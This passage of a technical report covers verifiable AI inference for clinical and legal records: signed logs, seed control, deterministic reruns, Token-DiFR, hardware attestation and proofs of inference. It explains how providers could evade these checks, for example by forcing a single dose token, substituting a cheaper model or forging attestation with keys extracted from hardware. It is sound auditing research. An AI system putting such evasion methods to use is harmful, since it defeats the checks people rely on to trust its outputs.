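Kao built a prototype and tested it on up to a million synthetic events. Each piece of evidence consists of a fixed number of hashes and a signature. Kao found that 8 to 12 hashes are often enough for clinical work, covering items such as the inputs, outputs, model version and policy in force. With 12 hashes, the evidence takes up about 450 bytes whether the event was a short question or a long case history, so an outsider can't guess what a record contains from its length.

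Creating one piece of evidence took 28.4 microseconds on one processor core. Kao calls the speed-up on 16 cores nearly linear, but throughput rose only eightfold, from 35,000 to 280,000 events per second. Either speed is fast enough for a hospital, where a model may take seconds to write each answer.

Kao also proves that nobody can make the same evidence fit two different events without finding two inputs with the same hash. In a second proof, Kao shows that an attacker without the signing key cannot produce valid evidence for an event the system never signed. The auditor still needs the full record as well as the hashes, in order to hash the original event again.

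*Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) proposes signed receipts for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. The system would check each answer against a set of policies before releasing it, then issue a receipt that binds the answer to the cited evidence. The receipt could show a lawyer which version of a statute the system cited, but not whether the statute supports the deadline given in the answer.

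This design is a proposal that Le Ray says has been neither deployed nor validated. Its targets are to cut confident errors by at least 20%, deliver 95% of answers within 900 milliseconds and keep the serving cost to at most 2.2 times the usual level. Kao's measurements make it plausible that the signing would add little overhead, but Kao did not measure whether the policy checks would reduce errors, which is the benefit a hospital or law firm would be paying for.

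### Selective reporting

An authentic record can mislead if someone chose it from many. Suppose the model recommends the reduced dose in 90% of runs and the standard dose in 10%. The probability that at least one of n independent runs recommends the standard dose is

1 − 0.9^n

An answer that the model gives 10% of the time has a 52% chance of appearing at least once in 7 runs and a 90% chance in 22. An answer that it gives 2% of the time needs 114 runs to reach a 90% chance.

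A doctor who has already given the standard dose could therefore ask 22 times and file only an answer that supports it. The record would be authentic, because the stated model did produce that answer from the stated input and seed, and a proof of inference for that run would be valid. But a court would learn little from the record about what the model usually recommends. The chance of getting at least one such answer is 10% with one attempt and 90% with 22.

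The most direct remedy is to log every request and show the auditor all the requests about the same patient or case. This can work even if the text is secret. In Yamakawa's profile, a law firm's identical questions produce identical hashes as long as the firm uses the same secret value for hashing, so an auditor can count exact repeats without reading them. Changing one word of a question produces an unrelated hash, but a hashed case number can still link the requests. Neither method would detect requests that a user made through a second account at another provider.

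Solberg's *Sable* derives the seed from a value that the client supplies. This stops the provider from trying many seeds, but the provider could still get a new answer in other ways. It could add a space to its hidden instructions, which may change the answer, so it should commit to those instructions before it sees the client's value. It could also report an error whenever it dislikes an answer and ask the client to try again. To prevent this, the log must include errors, and a retry must use the same value.

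The client can also cheat. A doctor who supplies the value that sets the seed can try 22 values and keep the answer they prefer. Combining the client's value with one that the provider committed to earlier would prevent either side from controlling the seed, but the doctor could still ask 22 times. At temperature zero the seed has no effect, and the obvious way to get a different answer is to reword the question. Control of the seed therefore cannot replace a complete log.

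### Confidentiality and deletion

A full generation record includes parts of a patient's medical file or a client's privileged conversation. One solution is to keep the text in a separate, protected store and put only its hash in the log. Anyone who later obtains the text can check that it matches the hash.

Hashing alone does not keep short or predictable text secret, because an outsider can hash every likely value and compare the results. For example, a drug may have only a few usual doses to try. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a plain hash of an unpublished Anthropic paper's title in November 2026, and that someone had worked out the title by the next morning. The usual defence is to mix in a long secret value, called a salt, before hashing. Yamakawa requires a different salt for each customer,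 and a keyed hash for short items such as case numbers. Kao lets the system's designer decide how to prepare each field for hashing, but warns that poor choices could undermine privacy.

A patient may have a right to have their data deleted, but an append-only log is meant to prevent deletion. Both drafts suggest encrypting the personal data and destroying the key when the data has to be deleted, which keeps the chain of hashes intact but makes the text permanently unreadable. Yamakawa adds an intermediate stage in which an independent custodian holds a recovery key, and a legal hold that stops all deletion once someone expects a lawsuit. The draft leaves open whether data protection law allows a provider to keep the remaining hashes.

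Once the key is gone, a court can confirm that a record existed on a certain date, but it can't confirm what the system advised unless somebody kept a copy. In the blood thinner example, the provider should keep the full text at least until the deadline for suing has passed, if the law permits.

Protecting privacy can also make selective reporting easier. The tree that lets a law firm reveal one record without exposing other clients' affairs also lets it reveal only one run out of 22. An auditor should therefore ask how many records concern the same case, as well as whether the disclosed record is genuine. The number of records and the time of each request can also be sensitive. For example, a burst of questions about a deadline the night after it passed could suggest to an opponent that the firm had missed it.

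### Signatures that must last for decades

A claim about the treatment of a newborn can reach court twenty years later. If the signature scheme used for the AI's records has been broken by then, a forger could work out the old signing key and produce a convincing record dated 2026.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the lattice problems behind ML-DSA, a signature standard meant to resist quantum computers. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the attack falls far short of breaking the standard. Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography already in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026, for The Record) reports that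 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed a new and valid discovery, separate from the lattice work. The centre's technology chief would not name the affected algorithms and said there was no immediate threat.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its own statement on 3 December. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards and plans to retire older algorithms sooner, but gave no new dates. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement doesn't name any algorithms either.

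In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the wording of advice by the US National Security Agency that 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or much weaker than experts believed. This would affect Ed25519, the signature scheme that Yamakawa's draft requires, as well as P-256, which the draft lists as an alternative. Kao's prototype uses a scheme of the same family. Valsorda's inference is the best public clue, but officials have not confirmed it. Even if it is wrong, a large enough quantum computer would break these schemes, so a provider that keeps records for decades needs a replacement.

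Old records can remain useful as evidence after a signature scheme fails if the archive has them timestamped again under a stronger scheme beforehand, along with their old signatures and timestamps. The new timestamp shows that the old signatures existed when forging them was still infeasible. The IETF published a standard for this kind of renewal, the Evidence Record Syntax, in 2007. Yamakawa's draft also recommends re-signing old evidence. For changing algorithms, it suggests signing with both the old and new ones for at least six months, then giving twelve months' notice. That timetable is reasonable for a planned change but far too slow if an algorithm is suddenly broken. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) covers the more general problem of replacing algorithms without interrupting a working system.

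Storage is a weak reason to delay switching to post-quantum signatures. An Ed25519 signature takes up 64 bytes, while one from ML-DSA-65, the post-quantum option in Yamakawa's draft, takes up 3,309. If a hospital system gives 10,000 answers a day and signs each one, the larger signatures would take up about 12 gigabytes a year.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the cryptographers' panel also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. A provider could sign each record with ML-DSA and each day's root with SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions. The lattice attack does not affect SLH-DSA, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. Cloudflare's *より良いポスト量子署名アルゴリズムが待っている理由* shows that signing with one compact version of SLH-DSA takes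 about 14,000 times as long as with the smallest version of ML-DSA. That would be a serious delay for every web connection, but it hardly matters for one signature a day.

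## Checking a record by running the model again

A provider can seal a record that names one model when it ran another. The most direct way to catch this is to give the recorded input to a trusted copy of the named model and compare the result with the recorded output. This re-execution check is not simple, because on most servers a model can give different outputs under the same conditions.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

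Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order of additions can therefore affect the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A language model does billions of additions for each token. Tiny differences in the totals can change which token scores highest, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

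Running a model again with the same input and settings can give a different result, mainly because the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, has changed. A patient's recommendation can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on which part of the chip finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) showed that this is not the main cause, since the same matrix multiplication gave identical results when repeated 1,000 times on a GPU. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of the batch with a sum of four numbers. When a request runs alone, the GPU splits the sum between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When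 four requests run together, there is enough work for both units, so one unit adds a, b, c and d in sequence, which can give a slightly different total because of rounding.

Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting at which chance should play no part. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so the difference did no harm. But if a model scored two drug doses almost equally, its answers could differ between runs in the same way, and only one of the doses might be safe.

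The same calculation can also give different results on different hardware. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-term calculation whose exact answer is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 GPU returns 0.0020, while an NVIDIA L40S GPU returns 0.

### Making the output repeatable

Kernels are the programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. An auditor could then rerun a recorded request on the same type of machine and check that the two outputs have the same hash.

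Fixing the order of addition slows the model down because the GPU can't choose the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut throughput by up to 74%, so in the worst case each answer takes almost four times as much computer time. Their system fills every batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size, so that ordinary fast kernels always add in the same order. It achieves 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels, but wastes most of its work when few requests are active. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more latency with custom kernels on one family of GPUs. That figure comes from the system's developers, and a provider with other hardware may not match it.

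A hospital's requests often share a server with requests that don't need to be repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing repeatable output cut the throughput of a batch of 11 by 56%, because all 11 had to use the slower kernels. It proposes instead generating tokens the fast way, recomputing them in a fixed way, and going back wherever the two results differ. Only the requests that need repeatable output are checked this way, which would suit a provider whose customers are mostly not medical. Even a fourfold increase in computing cost would be small compared with the cost of a doctor's time or a missed deadline.

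Buyers should test a vendor's "deterministic mode" on the model they intend to use. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two such modes, from the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang, each with two sets of kernels. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched in every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four showed differences in every kind of test. One test compared the scores a model computes while writing a text with those it computes when reading the finished text in one pass. An auditor would prefer to check records by reading because it is much faster, but with one vLLM combination, only 5 of 384 sets of scores for Gemma matched exactly. Most such differences are too small to change a token, but an auditor who required identical numbers would reject records from honest vendors.

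Qin and colleagues built a system that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models. They also proved, under stated assumptions, that its scores do not depend on batching. The guarantee holds for one fixed set of hardware and software. They point out that determinism does not make output correct, since a program that always returned zeros would also be deterministic.

Badash and colleagues worked out how several generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and order their sums, and reproduced the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. An auditor could use this method years later without the original hardware, but would need to know which GPU the provider used, so the generation record should include it.

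### Measuring the difference with Token-DiFR

Most providers do not run models deterministically, and an auditor may have different hardware. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how far an output departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced, allowing for the numerical noise that occurs even when the provider is honest. Its main method, Token-DiFR, requires the provider and the verifier to use the same random seed. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) notes that without a shared seed, a provider sampling above temperature zero can claim to have drawn any token that had a non-zero probability. The seed should depend on a value from the client, for the reasons given in the section on generation records.

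Many servers draw tokens with the Gumbel-max method, which gives each token the same probability as the formula in the first section. For every token j, the seed produces a random number u_j between 0 and 1, and the server computes

g_j = −ln(−ln u_j)

s_j = z_j + T · g_j

where z_j and T are again the token's score and the temperature. The server picks the token with the highest noisy score s_j. Since the seed fixes the noise g_j, an honest provider and verifier can disagree only if their values of z_j differ slightly.

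The verifier feeds the recorded prompt and answer through the trusted copy in one pass. At each position, the copy sees the text the provider actually produced up to that point, so one early disagreement does not make all the later tokens look wrong. The verifier then computes the gap between the token it would have picked and the one in the record:

gap = s_picked − s_recorded

The gap is zero if the two tokens are the same.

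Suppose the model gives "reduced" a score of 2.0 and "standard" a score of 1.6, and every other token has a negligible chance of being chosen. At temperature 1, the model would recommend the reduced dose about 60% of the time. This time, the noise is 0.1 for "reduced" and 0.7 for "standard", so the noisy scores are 2.1 and 2.3 and the model picks "standard". The gap is 0 if the recorded token is "standard" and 0.2 if it is "reduced".

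One gap proves little, so the verifier caps very large gaps, averages them over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it runs the same model on trusted machines and measures how large the average gets from numerical noise alone. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that a different but legitimate serving program produced gaps about as large as those caused by storing some of the model's numbers at lower precision. The verifier then has to decide whether to accept both and miss some real changes, or reject both and sometimes accuse honest providers.

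### What the tests found

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 2,000 prompts. They report that over 98% of tokens typically matched exactly, but the rates were 95% and 97% in two honest set-ups of the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They give most results as AUC, the probability that a random dishonest sample looks more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Token-DiFR reached an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, about the length of a short letter, when detecting a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits.

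Smaller changes took more text to detect. Storing the model's working memory of the conversation at lower precision typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For the largest model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to detect even with 10,000 tokens when the provider and verifier might use different GPUs.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on real services by sending 2,000 prompts to five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B, with the temperature set to zero. Groq's outputs were close to the reference model's. Outputs from Cerebras and DeepInfra were further away, but both companies were using an older prompt format with different system instructions, which probably explains much of the gap. A large gap therefore shows that the generation conditions differ from the stated ones, but not which condition differs or whether anyone cheated. The check is still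 useful to a hospital because, if a provider left a hidden instruction out of the record, a rerun without that instruction could expose the omission.

Temperature-zero checks need no shared seed, but a dishonest provider could run the real model only for requests at temperature zero. Ordinary requests are cheap enough to check too, since rerunning one answer with a few thousand tokens of context would cost about a cent at a few dollars per million tokens.

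### Fingerprints and distribution tests

Another approach compares the model's internal numbers, called activations, instead of its tokens. TOPLOC, a method from 2025, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. Karvonen and colleagues' alternative, Activation-DiFR, compresses thousands of activations into a few numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix that the provider and verifier share. The verifier reruns the text and measures the distance between its compressed result and the provider's. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit rounding with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

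Both kinds of fingerprint can show that a text is consistent with a model's computation, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write a recommendation by hand, run it through the genuine model and record the resulting activations, and the fingerprint would match. For advice about a dose, it matters whether the model chose the words, so fingerprints should supplement Token-DiFR, not replace it.

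Distribution tests check whether a service's answers, taken together, look like those of a trusted copy of the model. They need neither a seed nor activations. One such test draws about 100 reference answers for each prompt. These tests can reveal that a provider has switched models for most of its customers, but they cannot settle a dispute over a single answer, because the original model can also produce an unusual answer by chance.

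### One altered digit in a dose

Token-DiFR's main results concern changes that affect a whole text, but one token may harm a patient. The provider could force the model to write "5" instead of "2.5" and let it write the rest of the answer normally, to fit the wrong dose. With a single token, the AUC for detecting even a 4-bit model was about 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

Averaging makes a forced digit almost invisible. In the tests with Llama 3.1 8B on matching hardware, 99.9% of honest gaps were at most about 0.12. If the verifier caps gaps at that level, one forced digit raises the average over a 300-token answer by at most 0.0004. Karvonen and colleagues found better ways to detect rare faults, but their simulated fault affected 1% of tokens, and the hardest version took 10,000 tokens to detect reliably. Those tokens included about 100 faulty draws, whereas a forged dose involves only one.

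The verifier can instead check the dose token alone. If the model gave the recorded dose a very low probability, the gap will probably be very large. If both doses were plausible, the gap may be as small as the 0.2 in the example. On matching hardware, only about one genuine Llama token in 1,000 had a gap that large. For Qwen3-30B-A3B generated on one type of GPU and checked on another, more than one in 100 did. The rate will be higher for close decisions, because these figures cover all tokens, and most have no serious rival and match despite the noise. The check is therefore weakest when the wrong dose is plausible, which is also when a doctor is least likely to notice it.

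The auditor should also choose the token before looking at the results. If the gap exceeds some limit for one honest token in 1,000, and the gaps are independent, an honest 500-token answer has about a 39% chance of containing at least one such token. Someone who searches the whole answer for a suspicious token will therefore often find one, even when the answer is honest.

For high-risk advice, it is better for the provider to run the model deterministically, on hardware and software that the auditor can reproduce. A single different token in the auditor's rerun is then evidence that something in the record is wrong. Cryptographic proofs are similarly precise because they use exact integer arithmetic. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the verifier rejected a proof for the small model GPT-2 after one output token had changed.

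A rerun also shows how probable the model's answer was. In the example, a doctor or a court would learn that the odds in favour of the reduced dose were only 60 to 40. This may be more useful than knowing that the draw was fair, although a model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

### Who can hold a trusted copy

All these reruns require the model's weights. A hospital or an auditor can download the weights of an open-weight model, but, as Song points out, a client never has those of a closed one. With a closed model, Token-DiFR can help the provider find its own bugs, but it can't reassure an outsider who distrusts the provider.

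An independent auditor could hold a copy of the model under contract. The auditor would have to guard one of the provider's most valuable secrets and would also see the patient's or client's full prompt, so both the provider and the patient or client would have to trust it. In another arrangement, two competing companies run the same model and an outsider settles any disagreement. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol for this that needs relatively few rounds even for a long computation. The protocol works only if at least one company is honest. Both companies also need the model's weights, which rules out most closed models.

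Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, propose keeping the trusted copy of the model on the provider's premises. While the model runs, the provider saves the intermediate numbers between blocks of layers and sends their hashes to the client. The client later picks some blocks at random, and a protected part of the provider's hardware recomputes them and reports only whether they match. The client never sees the weights. The comparison allows for small numerical differences, so it may not settle which dose the model chose when two were nearly tied. Random checks are better at catching routine cheating than a single altered answer, so a client disputing a recommendation would do better to have all of its blocks checked.

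### When the provider retires the model

A dispute may begin years after the provider has replaced the model. A commitment to the old weights lets a court confirm that a surviving copy is the right one. If nobody has kept a copy, the court can't rerun the model, even if it can emulate the old GPU.

A record has to be checked with the version of the model that produced it, because a newer version under the same name could make a genuine record look false. Pal and colleagues compared models by their raw scores for short sequences of tokens. Differences between honest runs of the same model never exceeded about 11 on their scale, while a single further step of training produced a difference of at least 471.

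Providers are more likely to object to storing a model's weights because a copy can leak than because of the space it takes up. A model with 235 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 470 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. A hospital could ask for a contract under which an independent custodian keeps the weights encrypted until the deadline for lawsuits has passed. The custodian would also need the serving software, the hardware details and the honest test runs used to set the threshold.

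If the provider refuses, the hospital can ask for an auditor to do the check while the model is still in service. An auditor with access to the weights could rerun each high-risk recommendation on the day it is given, then sign and timestamp the result, including the gap at the dose or date. Years later, a court would have to rely on the auditor's word, but it would have evidence from someone other than the provider.

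## Having the hardware vouch for what ran

A re-execution check works only if someone outside the provider holds the model's weights, which companies with closed models rarely allow. With attestation, the model runs in a protected part of a server, and the server's chips sign a statement about the software they loaded there. The verifier checks the signatures without seeing the weights, and nobody has to rerun the model.

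Engineers call the protected part a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes its three properties. The processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the server's operating system never has, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a measurement, which is a hash of the software present at launch. On today's servers, a TEE is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own operating system and shares a physical server with others. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU, which usually does most of a language model's arithmetic.

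### One attested request

Suppose a hospital sends the blood thinner question to a model on a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, and Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, built systems on such hardware. Together, their designs give these steps:

1. The server's ordinary software, which the hospital does not have to trust, starts the virtual machine from an image file. Intel's TDX module hashes the image.
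2. The GPU starts in confidential mode, opens an encrypted session with the virtual machine and signs a report on its own firmware and settings.
3. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in a free field of the processor's report.
4. The processor adds its measurements to the report, and a special Intel program checks and signs it.
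5. The hospital's software checks that the signatures lead back to Intel and NVIDIA, that the report is fresh, and that every hash appears on a published list of approved software.
6. If all this is in order, the hospital encrypts the patient's data with the public key from step 3. Only the virtual machine can decrypt it.
7. The model answers, and the virtual machine signs the answer and returns it encrypted.

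Without step 3, the server's operator could show the hospital a genuine report from one machine and receive the patient's data on another.

The measurements cover the virtual machine's image, the TDX module, and the GPU's firmware and configuration. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a remote party can also check that the trusted components are up to date. The measurements do not cover anything the virtual machine loads later, which often includes the model's weights.

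### From loaded software to one answer

The report on the loaded software would be the same if the model had recommended the standard dose, and could be the same if the operator had given the approved program a cheaper model's weights. The report becomes evidence about a particular answer only if the measured software also hashes the weights, the input and the output, and signs the hashes.

Chantasantitam and colleagues' software hashes the question, the model, the answer and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. For a conversation, it also hashes the earlier questions and answers. It places these hashes in the report's free field, so Intel's signature covers them. A full record of how the answer was generated would also need the other conditions it was generated under.

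All this depends on the measured software being correct. If the software hashes a whole conversation but gives the model a shortened version, it will sign a false record of the input, and the hospital's checks will still pass. Attestation does not reveal selective reporting either, so the provider still needs a complete log.

With Llama 3.1 8B, Chantasantitam and colleagues took 43.3 seconds to produce one attested answer, compared with 14.5 seconds on the same protected machine without the extra hashing and signing. Hashing took 27 seconds, probably almost all of it spent on the 15 gigabytes of weights. A session of 50 questions took only 13% longer than without attestation, because the software did not rehash the weights for each question. A service that keeps the weights in protected memory could hash them once at startup. Breckenridge and colleagues also avoid requesting a new chip report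 for every answer. Their virtual machine signs each result with its own key and attaches the chip report that authenticates the key.

The protected software can also fetch a statute or a drug's prescribing information directly from a website and sign a statement naming that website. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shows where the data came from but not that the data are correct.

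### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared the same models with and without protection on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, made this comparison on the newer B200.

| Model | GPUs | Loss of throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | One H100 | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
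| Qwen3 8B, unmodified serving software | One B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3 30B | One H100 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 72B, adapted serving software | One B200 | About 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Nemotron 120B | One B200 | 2–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax 229B | Eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Eight B200s | 11% with short prompts, 2% with long ones | Asad and Grunseid |

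The size of the model explains little of this variation. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU calculates about as fast as before, and that the delay comes from encrypted communication. Each instruction that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. One common serving program sends about 185 instructions per round of token generation, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds. Most of this delay disappears when the software bundles the instructions and copies out each token without making the GPU wait. When a model runs on several GPUs, the traffic between them is also encrypted, which adds a delay that better software cannot remove.

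The loss is largest for short answers. For the MiniMax model, it fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to 1% for answers of 2,048, so it would be proportionally greater for a brief dose recommendation than for a long legal memo. Wang and colleagues also found that each request took 21% longer with the 7B model and 27% longer with the 30B model. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

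Other tests gave similar results. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4% to 8% on H100s. They also ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors without a GPU, where TDX caused losses of 6% to 11% on one processor and 12% to 24% across two. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested an 8B model on an H200 GPU, found that the loss shrinks as batches and prompts grow. The worst figure in the table is well below the worst loss from batch-invariant kernels.

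### Attesting facts about a model and its data

A hospital may also want evidence that the accuracy figure in a vendor's brochure is genuine and belongs to the model now answering questions. Property attestation extends signed statements to facts like these. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, the protected machine runs the accuracy test itself and signs the hashes of the model, the test questions and the score. If the model's hash matches the one in the signed statement about a patient's answer, the same model produced the test score and recommended the dose. The hospital can make this comparison without seeing the model's weights or the test questions.

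The system can also attest that a model came from particular training data. Such data may be too large for protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could replace a record after the software has hashed the file. The software therefore hashes each record as it reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result for each order. Multiplying the hashes solves this:

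H(D) = Π h(d_i, i) mod q

where d_i is record i of the dataset D, h is a hash function and q is a large prime number. The product is the same in any order, but including the position i means that swapping two records changes it.

This method takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record. It lengthened the training of a small model, GPT-2, by 6%, and a standard accuracy test of Llama 3.1 8B by 13%. Computing simple statistics about a dataset took 74% longer, because that task involves little other work. These delays seem acceptable for statements that a provider makes once per model. But the provider can still choose an easy test.

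### What current services attest

Breckenridge and colleagues report that many companies now run language models in hardware-isolated environments. What a customer can check depends partly on which cloud hosts the environment. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares the main clouds.

On Google Cloud, the ordinary Intel report shows that the hardware is genuine and the firmware is what Google intended, but not that the server is in a Google data centre. The engineer could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a report that looks the same. Google's Confidential Space, a more restricted service, adds a token signed by Google. Breckenridge and colleagues used this service for their prototype.

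Microsoft's Azure supplies a signature showing that the machine runs in Azure, but Intel's measurement there covers a layer of Microsoft's software, which manages the measurements of the customer's own system. Amazon's Nitro is the easiest to check, with one document and one chain of signatures leading to Amazon, but it does not encrypt memory, so the customer has to trust Amazon. Phala Cloud uses smaller hosting companies and supports a scheme in which human witnesses confirm who controls a particular server.

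Vendors often promote these services as a way to keep data private, and the services may not sign anything about individual answers. A hospital should ask for the reports themselves, the list of approved hashes and, for each answer, signed hashes of the weights, input and output.

### Who the verifier still has to trust

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip maker's control of its keys. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every processor they sell, and that a government could demand those keys, but calls this speculation.

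Firmware is harder to judge because outsiders can't read much of it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of NVIDIA's confidential mode, calls the mode a major step forward. It also found that the system encrypts messages between the processor and GPU but exposes some information about them, and that proprietary components still make the system harder to analyze.

Somebody must also decide which software belongs on the approved list. A hash identifies a file without revealing what the program does. An expert has to read the source code and confirm that it produces exactly that file, which is impossible for Google's firmware because Google has not published the source. If the provider writes the list alone, the hospital learns only that the provider ran software it had approved itself. An independent auditor should approve each version, and the list should be public so that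 the provider can't quietly add an entry for one customer.

A failed check does not prove cheating. NVIDIA warns that some GPUs with out-of-date drivers can fail attestation after a legitimate memory repair.

### When someone extracts a signing key

Chantasantitam and colleagues used a program for analysing security protocols to prove that an attacker who controls the server's software cannot forge their statements. The proof assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment to extract the secret keys that sign attestation reports. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that some of the keys came from fully updated machines, and that an attacker could use such keys to run AI workloads without protection despite NVIDIA's attestation. According to the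 Ritual engineer, the researchers also forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at the highest trust level.

Anyone who holds such a key can sign a report for software that never ran, so new reports signed with it can't be trusted. Old reports remain useful only if they have an outside timestamp from before the theft. Often nobody will know when the theft happened, and the maker may revoke the key too late. Breckenridge and colleagues note that a credential from a compromised machine stays valid once issued, so a hospital should recheck old reports whenever a maker revokes a key.

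Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, however, lists fixes from December 2025 for a different attack that also requires physical access. New firmware could address that problem, but according to the Ritual engineer, no update can repair the memory encryption in existing chips. An earlier Intel white paper had presented TDX as a way for customers to avoid having to trust a cloud's operators, although it promised protection against only "many" hardware attacks.

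### When the operator is the suspect

Physical attacks matter less if the hospital trusts the server's operator and both fear outsiders, such as hackers or other customers of the same cloud. To reach the hardware, an outsider would have to get past the data centre's guards and locks, and the operator wants to keep intruders out.

Attestation is weakest when a hospital suspects the operator itself, for example of substituting a cheaper model. The operator already has the server, can open it in private, can take as long as necessary and can profit from each forged report. This is also when hospitals and law firms most need attestation, because many of the doubts that lead them to ask for proof are about the provider.

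One remedy is for the provider to run its model on another company's cloud, so that it would need that company's help to extract a key. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the Ritual post, argues that a large cloud company would not steal from its customers because a single whistleblower could destroy its business. This argument is reasonable, but less so for a small, little-known host.

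The hospital would still need evidence that the server is in that cloud. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) acknowledge in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that Intel's attestation alone cannot show this. In this Internet-Draft, they propose a statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner, signed by the owner or another party rather than by Intel. The statement lasts five years by default, though they advise shorter periods. Even a current statement does not show whether anyone has opened the server.

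A hospital could instead keep the server on its own premises, but then a patient who sues would have to trust the hospital not to have forged the record. Having two independent operators run the same model and compare results would put the patient's data at risk in two places. Cryptographic proofs of inference don't depend on who holds the server, because they need no trusted hardware.

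## Proving the computation cryptographically

To make a proof of inference, the provider runs the model and then does a large amount of extra computation to produce a file, the proof. Anyone can check that file against the provider's commitment at any later time, without the weights. The claim proved is

y = F(W, x, r)

where W stands for the committed weights, x for the full prompt, r for the seed and y for the answer. Solberg points out that, unlike the other methods, such a proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone.

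Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, can prove the computation behind a short consultation in one or two minutes on a single GPU, but neither yet does everything a hospital would need.

### Why checking can cost less than computing

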